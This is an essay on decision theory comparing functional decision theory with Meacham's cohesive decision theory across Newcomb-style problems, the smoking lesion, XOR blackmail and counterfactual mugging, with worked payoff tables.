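| Output on seeing B full | Expected payoff | If q = 1 |
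|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 | $11,000 |

The second half of each sum covers the case where the box is empty, even though she can see that it is full. If she conditioned on what she sees, she would take both boxes, as she would under EDT and CDT. One line of the paper's worked example includes the condition that she has seen a full box, but it is missing from the sums that follow, so its inclusion is probably a slip.

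FDT as written is therefore updateless in that the agent doesn't condition on her observation before she chooses, but not fully so, because she evaluates one output at a time instead of ranking whole strategies. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which she chooses a policy for all possible observations, though they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. Soares and Levinstein, whose formula has no term for observations, describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's updateless decision theory.

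This leaves open which observations P already reflects. The one-boxing result requires a P that doesn't reflect the agent's seeing the million, but the paper gives no general rule for which earlier observations to leave out. FDT thus raises its own version of the question of where an agent's "initial" credences begin.

### Why a lesion is different from a predictor

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of other people get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent doesn't know whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

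If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the numbers match those in Newcomb's problem. Under EDT, refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so she should refrain. Under CDT, she should smoke, because smoking doesn't cause cancer. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent can't both take one box and smoke, since the two problems have the same structure, but an agent who follows FDT does both.

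She treats the cases differently because the predictor made the forecast by modelling her decision function, whereas the lesion did not arise from any such model. When she supposes a different output, the forecast changes with it, but her chance of having the lesion stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by imagining a causal agent who is offered two binding commitments, each early enough to make a difference if anything could. The causal agent would eagerly commit to one-boxing, because that would raise her chance of a million, but would turn down a commitment not to smoke, because it would do nothing for her health.

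The formal version is more awkward because the lesion affects what the agent wants, which is an input to her decision function. People with and without the lesion therefore compute the function on different inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares use two variables, one for what she would do if she liked smoking and one for what she would do if she slightly disliked it. The lesion determines which variable controls her act, and she can't tell which it is. Suppose she likes smoking, and let p be her probability of having the lesion. Choosing the output "smoke" then adds p × $1,000 to her expected payoff. If p is 0.2, it adds $200.

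Eells had objected that an agent who doesn't know whether she likes smoking is a strange subject for a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that the problem is unfair to EDT, because in a population of EDT followers nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

They offer a better case in its place. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to ask her for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. When the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying, because her paying would prove that the house is sound. Under FDT, the output of her decision procedure affects whether the letter arrives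 but not whether there are termites. If t is the probability of termites, being someone who pays costs her an extra $1,000 × (1 − t) on average and never prevents the damage. FDT therefore recommends refusing, as does CDT.

Soares and Levinstein also argue that, because nothing can make a fixed function return a different result for the same inputs, a graph can't have an arrow from a lesion to the function's output. They apply this to a case from James Joyce, in which an agent must decide whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. Not shooting has a utility of 0, while shooting has a utility of 10 without the lesion and −30 with it.

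In the version Soares and Levinstein work out, the lesion makes it more likely that the agent is wired to shoot automatically, and FDT determines her act only when the wiring leaves the choice open. Shooting is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, so FDT recommends shooting. They accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors that FDT doesn't control. The reply is reasonable, but a causal theorist can say something similar about people who take two boxes and find B empty.

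### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

Once she is in the city, she should not pay according to CDT, because she has nothing more to gain. The same is true according to EDT, since she already knows that she is safe and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. An agent who follows either theory can foresee this in the desert. She can't honestly say that she will pay, so the driver will probably leave her there.

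Under FDT, the driver's judgement depends on what the agent's decision function returns for someone who has reached the city. Suppose the driver judges this correctly 99% of the time. If the function returns "pay", the expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If it returns "don't pay", the expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Paying has the lower expected loss, so she pays even though she is already safe.

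Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes. In each, the agent gets a large benefit if someone predicts that she will then give up $1,000. Yet some philosophers think she should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the vivid descriptions may be misleading people, or that the hitchhiker's debt to someone who saved her life affects their intuitions. They conclude that we shouldn't trust intuitions much when they are so sensitive to framing.

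But the debt may be a good reason to pay. Someone who thinks people should keep their word to a rescuer can consistently pay the driver and take both boxes. For this person, the hitchhiker case gives FDT little support. The case would be a cleaner test if the agent cared only about her own survival and money, but then it is less obvious that she should pay.

### Acting without a binding commitment

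Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow FDT don't need binding commitments, because "they can simply adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly". Making a commitment takes foresight and may require giving something up. An agent who follows FDT acts as she would ideally have committed herself to act. This is very close to how Meacham describes his own rule. Both papers on FDT cite him as a forerunner, but neither compares its rule with his.

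One commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, questions whether FDT avoids the need for binding. Some arguments for FDT assume that a causal agent cannot bind himself but could decide to follow FDT. Making that decision before anyone predicted his behaviour would be a way of binding himself. The commenter asks why he could bind himself in this way but not in others.

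A defender can answer that FDT is about what an agent should do now, whether or not she decided earlier to follow it. This answer works if she has always followed FDT, but is less clear for someone who converts to FDT in front of the boxes. If the predictor modelled her yesterday as a causal agent, it modelled a different function, and the output of her new one makes no difference to what is in the box. She benefits only if the predictor foresaw her conversion.

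### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

If a function returns "take one box" for a given input, it is mathematically impossible for it to return anything else for that input. An agent who considers what would happen if it returned the other output is therefore supposing something impossible, much as if she supposed that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

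In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which draws on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz says that we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions. In mathematics, people usually suppose a falsehood to derive a contradiction from it, and anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent reasoned this way, she could conclude that B would be empty if FDT recommended two boxes, but she could equally conclude that B would contain a million, or a round square.

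He also doubts that her credences would still obey the laws of probability. If she remains certain of basic arithmetic, and arithmetic entails that the function returns "one box", then those laws require her to be certain of that output. But she is supposing that the function returns "two boxes", so she gives "one box" a probability of zero. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected utility from more basic constraints on preference and belief, applies to FDT. According to Schwarz, the theorem assumes that credences stay coherent when an agent supposes something.

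A third worry is how much else changes under the supposition. We understand fairly well what it means to suppose that a particular event happened at a particular time, but a claim about what a function returns has no place or date. If the agent supposes that the function returns a different output for one problem, it is unclear whether she may hold its outputs for other problems fixed. If she can't, she might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

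In reply, Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians have no trouble reasoning about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. This is only a partial answer, because those mathematicians don't yet know which one is impossible. An FDT agent may be almost certain that she will take one box, but she still has to consider what would happen if her function returned two-boxing.

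Demski, commenting on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, answers Schwarz's point about probability by appealing to logical induction, a method for assigning credences to mathematical claims without being certain of everything that follows from what one knows. He grants that logical induction has so far produced something closer to EDT than to the suppositions FDT needs. He also thinks that every decision theory will eventually face the problem. For example, a computer program that could prove what it will do would still have to compare its options.

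Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT has its own impossible suppositions, because a causal agent imagines that her act changes while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that when a causal theorist asks what would happen if you took one box, she is considering a scenario in which your decision function returns "one box". He thinks the standard formulations of CDT don't require anything impossible. FDT's problem therefore seems worse, at least for agents who can't prove in advance what they will do.

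Another option is to avoid impossible suppositions. Schwarz asks why the agent can't suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in her present problem, which is an ordinary possibility. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post, proposes something similar. The agent sets aside some of what she knows, such as that box B is full. She then compares consistent worlds in which a function with a different output replaces hers, both in her own head and in every process linked to it.

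These worlds contain no contradictions, but the agent still has to know which processes are linked to her function. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a related proposal for this reason. An agent who imagines using another function must also imagine that everyone who predicted her actual function had made a different prediction, and she needed a theory to work out that their predictions would differ.

She can't solve this just by asking what she would expect if she learned that her function returned a given output. Bentham's Bulldog points out that doing so would turn FDT into an updateless form of EDT. If a gene were correlated with two-boxing, learning that her function returned "two boxes" would be evidence that she had the gene. She would then treat the gene like a predictor, though FDT was supposed to distinguish the two.

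### Whether anything else runs the agent's algorithm

MacAskill argues that most predictors don't run the agent's algorithm. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or might paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, expecting her to find it hard to resist. With the usual prizes, a predictor only slightly better than chance is enough to create a Newcomb problem. In most such cases, FDT seems to treat the link between prediction and choice as mere correlation and recommend two boxes. But one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was a large part of the motivation for FDT, and MacAskill doesn't think the appeal of one-boxing depends on whether the predictor ran a simulation.

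Demski is willing to take two boxes when the prediction is this crude, but he suggests that the case may be less clear-cut than it looks. If some Scots take two boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, an agent who read the same tale might suppose that if she chose differently, these people would too. That could slightly change the facts the predictor relies on.

Bentham's Bulldog develops the objection with two methods of prediction that always agree. One tests for a gene and the other simulates the agent. Under FDT, the agent should take two boxes if the predictor used the first method and one if the predictor used the second. Suppose that both methods send a signal, and that whichever signal arrives first determines what goes in the box. It seems absurd that her choice should depend on which one arrived first. A functional theorist has to say that the methods agree about what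 she actually does but would disagree if her function returned something else. This answer is consistent, but it relies on the kind of supposition that still lacks an account.

MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that is like ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign has the opposite meaning there, but different functions if it has the same meaning, and nothing inside the calculators settles which interpretation is right. Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm likewise depends on how we interpret it, so FDT's advice would depend on an arbitrary choice. If we allow every interpretation, some part of the US economy might count as running the agent's algorithm, and when she considers choosing differently,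 she would have to suppose that it changed too.

Demski replies that we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say which organisms are suffering. He agrees that a good account shouldn't link her choice to the economy. He also suggests that the consequences of a different output might be partly subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian. Soares and Levinstein concede that a complete version of FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms, since a predictor may use only a decent approximation of the agent.

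A "pragmatic" version of FDT from 2026 avoids defining sameness. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for a process in the world whose inputs and outputs she can match with those of her own decision procedure. MacAskill's two calculators match once we relabel the minus signs, so it doesn't matter what the signs mean. She checks whether a match is genuine by ordinary methods, such as comparing code, searching for inputs on which the two processes differ, or testing a predictor in randomised trials. She departs from CDT only if she can gain by treating the match as genuine, after allowing for the chance that it isn't.

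Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem is always right if the match is real, and otherwise the agent's choice gives her no information about the box. Let m be her probability that the match is real. Her expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is m × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so she should take one box if m is above 0.1%. If the predictor relied on a gene, she takes both boxes, because she has no reason to think the gene would change with her decision. An accidental match with the economy wouldn't matter either, unless she could identify it and profit from it.

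This gives the agent something she can do, and it makes the indeterminacy much less damaging. But she still has to judge whether the other process would have matched her had she chosen differently, and a record of past agreement doesn't settle that by itself. The advice also depends on how good she is at finding matches, so two people facing the same predictor could rightly choose differently because only one had worked out how the predictor operates.

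## Whether the two theories recommend the same acts

Agents who follow FDT and agents who follow the cohesive rule both act as they would ideally have committed themselves to act, so one might expect them to do the same things. In a footnote to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, published in July 2026, Elias Schmied calls Meacham's cohesive decision theory the closest academic relative of FDT and writes that it has "seemingly the exact same recommendations (modulo a theory of counterfactuals)". He does not test this claim on particular problems. Meacham does not make the claim himself, since his paper came out seven years before the first papers on FDT.

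"Modulo" here means "apart from differences in". A theory of counterfactuals is an account of what to hold fixed and what to vary when supposing that an agent takes an option. EDT, CDT and FDT disagree about this, so the qualification might cover only a technicality or almost everything in dispute. Comparing the verdicts problem by problem will show which.

### Two separate questions

Decision theories differ over whether an agent should take account of what she has observed before she ranks her options, and over how she should suppose that she takes each option. A LessWrong post, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, calls the answer to the second question a "supposition rule". The rule specifies what the agent supposes to be different, what she holds fixed, and what she lets vary with her decision. Two people can agree completely about what causes what and still use different supposition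 rules.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli use the same two questions to classify theories in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. With Meacham's theories added, their classification looks like this:

| How the agent supposes an option | Updates on observations first | Ranks strategies by prior credences |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential: as news | EDT | Cohesive rule, evidential version |
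| Causal: by tracing its effects | CDT | Cohesive rule, causal version |
| Functional: as the output of her decision function | "Updateful FDT" | FDT, updateless decision theory |

MacDermott and colleagues call the first two theories in the right-hand column "updateless EDT" and "updateless CDT". The two versions of the cohesive rule belong in that column because they rank whole strategies using initial credences.

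Updateful FDT seems to have had no defenders before their paper, but considering it helps separate the effects of the two choices. An agent who follows it takes one box when box B is opaque and cooperates with her twin, as under FDT, but unlike under FDT, she takes both boxes when they are transparent and full. So FDT's verdict on the transparent boxes depends on not updating, while its verdict on the twin comes from its way of supposing.

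Ranking strategies is not enough by itself to make a theory recommend taking only the full box. If an agent first conditions on seeing a full box and then compares strategies, she is already certain of the million, so the best strategy is to take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that she must both choose a strategy and stop conditioning on what she has observed.

Updateless decision theory is harder to classify. MacDermott and colleagues note that Wei Dai intended it to be evidential, but they classify it as functional because it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion. Another LessWrong post, *Coherent care*, argues against reconciling the theory with EDT by saying that it simply applies EDT's standard to policies and so answers a different question.

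### Two readings of the causal version

Meacham describes the causal version of the cohesive rule in two ways that can lead to different choices, so we have to settle which one to use before comparing the two theories' verdicts. In his formula, CS is the proposition that the agent "will act in accordance with a particular comprehensive strategy". But he also says that the rule prescribes what she "would have bound herself to had she the ability to do so".

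Suppose a predictor studies a woman on Friday and fills or empties box B, and on Monday she chooses whether to take B alone or both boxes. On what we can call the conduct reading, she supposes that her acts fit a certain strategy and considers only what those acts would cause. Her choice on Monday has no effect on Friday's prediction. If her initial credence that B will be full is p, taking B alone scores p × $1,000,000 and taking both scores $1,000 more, so she takes both.

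On the early-binding reading, she supposes that she bound herself to the strategy at the start, before Friday. A predictor who is right 99% of the time would probably have detected this. Taking B alone then has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both, so she takes B alone.

The formula itself supports the conduct reading, because it mentions only what the agent does, and imaging moves credence to the closest world in which she does it. The prediction could change only if it depended on some earlier act that the strategy also covers, as it might if the predictor had watched her choose between similar boxes on Thursday. In a footnote that also fits this reading, Meacham admits that his rules can require one-boxing with transparent boxes, but he says this only of the evidential versions.

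His description of the rule's purpose supports early binding. His use of a prediction made before birth to show that binding may not help causal agents also supports it, though less directly, because he wouldn't need such an early prediction if binding could never influence predictions.

Meacham's definition of a binding act doesn't resolve the matter. He stipulates that binding oneself to a strategy has the same relevant outcome as following it from that point on. But if the predictor can detect binding, a woman who binds herself on Thursday gets a full box, while a woman who just happens to take one box on Monday may not. The stipulation holds only if "following" a strategy from Thursday includes already being disposed to follow it. So the formula, read literally, recommends taking both boxes, even though the idea that motivates it recommends taking one.

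MacDermott and colleagues build the early-binding reading into their version of updateless CDT. Their diagrams have a separate variable for the agent's decision rule, which influences both her act and the prediction. An agent who intervenes on this variable takes one box. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar variant of CDT in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). They regard choosing a policy as roughly what CDT itself would recommend to an agent who wants to keep pursuing the same target.

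Even on this reading, binding can't influence a prediction that someone has already made. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, CDT advises an agent to stop using CDT for future problems but to keep using it for any Newcomb-like problem already under way. Schmied doubts that this matters for people, because no one has been modelling people's earlier selves accurately enough. He may be right, but the two theories recommend the same acts only if they do so in unlikely cases too.

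### Verdicts on seven problems

MacDermott and colleagues give verdicts for the opaque boxes, the transparent boxes and the twin. Meacham discusses only versions of Newcomb's problem, so the other verdicts for the cohesive rule in this table come from applying his formula to the remaining problems.

| Problem | Cohesive, evidential | Cohesive, causal (conduct) | Cohesive, causal (early binding) | FDT |
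|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box B | B alone | Both | B alone | B alone |
| Opaque box B, prediction before birth | B alone | Both | Both | B alone |
| Transparent boxes, B full | B alone | Both | B alone | B alone |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mugging with a digit of pi, initially unknown | Pay | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

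Except in the second row, the early-binding column assumes that the agent binds herself before anyone predicts her choice.

The evidential version of cohesive decision theory still recommends one-boxing if the predictor acted before the agent was born. Following a one-boxing strategy is just as good evidence of a favourable prediction made a century ago, so the scores are still $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. FDT also recommends one-boxing, but for a different reason: "Subjunctive dependence is not time-sensitive" (Soares and Levinstein). If the predictor instead relied on a gene that is common among one-boxers and did not model anyone's reasoning, the evidential version would still favour one box, but FDT would recommend taking both.

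In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the transparent boxes problem, the evidential cohesive rule and FDT recommend the same strategy and give the same figures. Under each, taking only B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty scores $990,010, while always taking both scores $11,000.

In Meacham's version, however, the two theories can disagree because FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, evaluates one output at a time. This reason has nothing to do with counterfactuals. Suppose the agent sees that B is full and is certain that she would take both boxes if it were empty. If her output on seeing it full is "B alone", either prediction would come true, so the stingy predictor leaves B empty and she gets $1,000. If her output is "both", she always takes both boxes. That policy is worth $11,000, so she takes both.

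The same thing happens if she sees that B is empty and is certain she would take both if it were full. Changing only her output for the empty box would make her one of the people who cannot play. So she can be stuck with a pair of outputs worth $11,000, because she would have to change both at once to get $990,000. A cohesive agent avoids this by comparing whole strategies.

Neither paper contains this calculation, and the trap arises only under narrow conditions. If being barred from the game counts as getting nothing, the agent who sees a full box avoids the trap as long as she is less than 99% confident that she would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which selects whole policies, also avoids the trap. Choosing policies therefore makes a difference here with only one agent and a predictor, although they thought it did so only in some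 problems with several agents.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, under either causal reading, the agent's initial credence that her twin will cooperate stays the same whatever strategy she supposes she follows. Defecting therefore always scores $1,000 more. Binding herself early doesn't help because it doesn't influence her twin in the other room. Under the evidential version, she cooperates if the probability that their choices match is above 50.05%. MacDermott and colleagues point out that updating is irrelevant here, since neither player observes anything before choosing. So causal cohesive theory and FDT disagree in this case only about counterfactuals.

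In the smoking lesion problem, if the lesion makes people more likely to follow a strategy of smoking, then following that strategy is evidence of having the lesion. With the usual numbers, refraining scores $990,000 and smoking scores $11,000, so the evidential version recommends refraining, as listed in the table.

But the lesion is supposed to work by making people love smoking, and Meacham treats an agent's utilities as part of her decision problem. People with and without the lesion then face different problems, and they could all follow the same strategy, such as smoking if and only if one likes it. In that case, following the strategy is no evidence of having the lesion. Smoking when she likes it then adds p × $1,000 to the agent's score, where p is her initial credence that she has the lesion, and FDT gives the same figure.

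This avoids the disagreement only if a strategy includes what the agent would do in problems she never faces. If a strategy includes only what she actually does, refraining is still evidence that she has no lesion, and the evidential version again recommends refraining. The fair-coin version of counterfactual mugging depended on the same ambiguity.

### XOR blackmail

The termite letter is usually called XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", because it arrives only if either the woman has termites or she will pay the $1,000, but not both. The case comes from Soares and Fallenstein, and it is a useful test because ordinary EDT and FDT clearly recommend different acts.

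Suppose her initial credence that she has termites is 1%, and that the predictor never makes a mistake. There are two strategies to compare.

| Strategy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter arrives | Letter arrives, −$1,000 | No letter, −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter arrives | No letter, $0 | Letter arrives, −$1,000,000 | −$10,000 |

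The score for paying is 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990. The score for refusing is higher, at 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,000, so the evidential version of the cohesive rule recommends that she refuse.

Ordinary EDT recommends paying, because once the letter has arrived, paying would mean that she has no termites. The two evidential theories use the same kind of supposition and disagree only because ordinary EDT first takes account of the letter's arrival. Before the letter arrives, her strategy is evidence only about whether she would get a letter if she had termites or if she didn't, and not about whether she has them.

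The exact starting point matters much less here than in counterfactual mugging, because refusing scores higher than paying unless she was certain of termites all along. A comment on Schmied's essay adds that she need only imagine committing herself before the letter came. The termites could already have been in the house, as long as she didn't yet know.

CDT, FDT and both readings of the causal cohesive rule also recommend refusing, but not all for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by asking what would have happened if an agent with termites had paid. Their causal agent says he would still have received the letter and lost another $1,000. Their functional agent says the predictor would never have sent the letter. A causal cohesive agent would agree with the functional agent under the early-binding reading, but with the causal agent under the conduct reading.

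A small correlation can also reverse the evidential version's verdict. Suppose careless people are slightly more likely both to neglect their houses and to ignore letters, so that 1.2% of refusers have termites but only 1% of payers do. The strategy of refusing then has an expected value of −$12,000 and the strategy of paying −$10,990, so the evidential cohesive agent should pay, even though paying does nothing about termites. If 1% of payers have termites, she should pay whenever more than about 1.1% of refusers have them. Under FDT she should still refuse, because whether she has termites doesn't depend on the output of her decision function.

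A defender of the evidential version could reply that the woman may already know how careless she is, in which case her strategy gives her no further evidence about her house. But the cohesive rule uses her initial credences, which may not include this knowledge. Judging strategies from this early starting point removes some of the evidence that usually stops such correlations from affecting EDT's recommendations.

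### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Counterfactual mugging becomes harder to assess if a distant digit of pi replaces Omega's coin. An odd digit counts as tails and an even one as heads. The woman learns that the digit is odd, and Omega asks her for the $100.

With a coin, we could start from a time before the toss. The digit of pi was always odd, so we can only start from a time before she knew that. What she would have bound herself to do then depends entirely on her initial credences about a mathematical fact she hadn't yet worked out.

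If her initial credences in an even and an odd digit are each one half, paying scores $4,950 under the evidential version, as it did with the coin. More generally, paying is better than refusing if her initial credence in an even digit is above about 1%. But standard probability theory requires certainty about mathematical truths. If she met that requirement from the start, paying scores −$100, so she should refuse.

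Meacham represents beliefs by a probability function over possibilities and calculates scores by summing over possible worlds. A strict reading of this favours refusing, because there is no possible world in which the digit is even. His suggestions about what "initial" means could lead to different verdicts. A real person's first credences might well leave the digit open, but then they would not be fully rational by the usual standard. An ideal subject would presumably know the digit without any evidence. So would someone with the ur-priors she ought to have, if that "ought" requires certainty about mathematics.

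FDT accommodates this kind of ignorance more readily. Yudkowsky and Soares include variables for the results of calculations in the agent's model, and she can be uncertain about their values. One such variable, for 6288 + 1048, "hopefully" puts most of its probability on 7336. If the model leaves the digit open, FDT recommends paying. But the agent has since learned the digit, and the formula does not specify whether her model should reflect this. Although FDT omits the step of conditioning on an observation, it is unclear whether working out a digit of pi counts as an observation or as an improvement in the calculations she uses to choose.

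Schmied discusses a similar problem with a deterministic coin. He thinks a naive form of FDT, like Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, does worse there than his own proposal, which is to do what one would have precommitted to do. He worries that once the agent knows how the coin landed, the other result could never have been real, so a theory that updates leaves it out. But a deterministic physical coin is an easier case than pi, because it would have landed the other way if the conditions before the toss had been slightly different, and someone who doesn't know those conditions can coherently give each side a probability of one half.

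The table assumes that the digit is open at the start for every theory. If we drop that assumption for only one of two theories, they will disagree about the prior, even if they use the same theory of counterfactuals. Updateless decision theory has not solved this problem either. According to *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, its use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty was meant as a placeholder.

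### Putting FDT's way of supposing into Meacham's formula

The colon in Meacham's formula is a placeholder too. He fills it with conditioning or imaging, but nothing prevents us from filling it with FDT's kind of supposition. Neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares take this step. Let F be the agent's decision function, understood as assigning an act to each decision problem. The formula becomes

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : do(F = CS)) × iu(wᵢ)

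To score a strategy, the agent sets all the outputs of her decision function to what the strategy prescribes. She then recalculates whatever depends on those outputs, including her own acts, her twin's acts and the predictions of anyone who has modelled her, and leaves everything else at its initial probability. Finally, she looks up what the best strategy prescribes for the problem she faces.

With this change, the cohesive rule gives the verdicts in the FDT column:

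- Her twin's choice now changes with hers, so cooperating scores $1,000,000 and defecting scores $1,000.
- A prediction made before her birth also changes, as long as the predictor modelled her reasoning. Taking B alone scores $990,000 and taking both scores $11,000.
- Neither the lesion nor the termites change, so she smokes and refuses to pay. She refuses even if refusers have termites more often.
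- If her initial credences leave the digit of pi open, she pays Omega.

The result is very close to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in the version that ranks whole mappings from inputs to outputs. It resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred version of FDT, which also compares policies. It inherits FDT's main difficulty, which is how to suppose that a function has an output it doesn't have. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein describe two partial attempts to formalise updateless decision theory and conclude that no satisfactory account of such suppositions exists.

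One difference remains even after the change. Meacham's main formula uses the agent's initial utilities, while FDT seems to use the goals she has when she decides. So if her values change, she should keep acting on her old ones under the modified formula but act on her new ones under FDT. Using current utilities, as in CoEU2, removes this disagreement. It does not arise for Dai's program, because the program's preferences never change.

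### How much the qualification covers

For the causal version, the phrase "modulo a theory of counterfactuals" sets aside substantial disagreement with FDT. On the conduct reading, the causal version agrees with FDT about only two of the seven problems, the smoking lesion and XOR blackmail, and ordinary CDT already agrees with FDT about both. On the early-binding reading, the two theories agree about five problems and disagree about the twin and the prediction before birth. In both of these, no commitment by the agent, however early in her life, could influence the twin's choice or the prediction.

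The evidential version agrees with FDT about every problem in the table except the smoking lesion, and perhaps about that one too. Schmied seems to mean something like this when he says that his approach "just works" with EDT. MacDermott and colleagues similarly think that updateless EDT differs from FDT only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, and they call it "probably an adequate substitute". The evidential version also has a practical advantage, since applying it requires knowing only how decision rules correlate with outcomes, which one can in principle learn by watching similar agents. Nobody knows how to learn from observation what depends on a decision function in FDT's sense.

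That conclusion may be too optimistic. The example of the careless homeowners is well defined, and a difference of only about a tenth of a percentage point in termite rates is enough to make the evidential version recommend paying. Small correlations between people's habits of choice and their circumstances are presumably common. The evidential version agrees with FDT about the standard problems partly because those problems leave such correlations out.

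Schmied's claim is nearly right if both theories use the same way of supposing, but it needs three further conditions. The theories must start from the same prior, including the same uncertainty about mathematics. They must also judge outcomes by the same utilities, and both must compare whole strategies. None of these conditions concerns counterfactuals, but if any of them fails, the theories can differ on what an agent should do.

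## Whether better results show that a decision rule is correct

Supporters of the cohesive rule and of FDT both appeal to results, such as one-boxers ending up richer when both boxes are transparent. Meacham suggests that if we expect followers of one theory to be generally richer than followers of another, this seems to be a prima facie reason to favour the first, one that other reasons could outweigh. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on results much more heavily. They write that utility "has primacy", and that FDT's success in achieving it is why they think FDT is a more useful and general theory of rational choice.

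Evidential theorists have used the same argument against CDT. They can ask, in Gibbard and Harper's words, "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" because causal theorists agree with them that, when box B is opaque, one-boxers will usually get the million and two-boxers will usually get $1,000.

### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor fills the box for people she expects to act irrationally, so of course irrational people end up rich. Meacham accepts that this reply is consistent but finds it unsatisfying. Every theory counts the acts it recommends as rational, and an evidential theorist will deny that an act can be irrational if people predictably get a large reward for it in advance.

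Greene adds that the reply misdescribes the case, because the predictor rewards people she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. A predictor who rewarded irrationality as such would create a very different problem. Greene thinks people who judge rationality by the effects of single acts should accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

Causal theorists have a better reply in the smoking lesion problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, imagines a healthy non-smoker asking a smoker with cancer, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can answer that he has the lesion, through no fault of his own. Nearly everyone accepts this answer, so we don't always have reason to choose an act because people who choose it tend to do well. Their success has to depend on their choice in the right way, and the theories disagree about what that way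 is.

### Two cases in which EDT does badly

The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem shows that people who follow EDT do not always end up rich. Gibbard and Harper used this case to suggest that an argument that also counts against EDT cannot be a good reason to prefer EDT to CDT.

Meacham takes a second case from Frank Arntzenius, in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten baseball games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. Before each game, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win your bet, and then you bet on one of the teams.

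| The predictor's announcement | Bet on the Yankees | Bet on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| You will win | +$1 | +$2 |
| You will lose | −$2 | −$1 |

After either announcement, an evidential agent expects to be $1 better off with the Red Sox, so she bets on them every time. In ten bets she wins one and loses nine on average, which totals 1 × $2 − 9 × $1 = −$7. According to Meacham, a causal agent ignores the announcement because it has no effect on the game. She bets on the Yankees every time and can expect 9 × $1 − 1 × $2 = +$7.

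In this comparison, CDT clearly recommends betting on the Yankees only if the agent keeps her 90% credence in them after hearing the announcement. But if she expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she should infer that the Red Sox will win, which makes a bet on the Red Sox look better. If she leans towards the Red Sox instead, she should infer that the Yankees will win. This is another case of decision instability.

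The evidential version of the cohesive rule avoids both bad results. With transparent boxes, it has the agent take B alone when B is full. In the betting case, it ranks strategies by what the bettor believed before any announcement, so always betting on the Yankees scores $7 and always betting on the Red Sox scores −$7. She doesn't have to consider strategies that vary with the announcement, because Meacham excludes players who would make a true announcement impossible. If a player would bet on the Red Sox when told she will win and on the Yankees when told she will lose, the predictor can't make a true announcement before a game the Yankees will win. With the opposite strategy, the predictor can't make one before a game the Red Sox will win.

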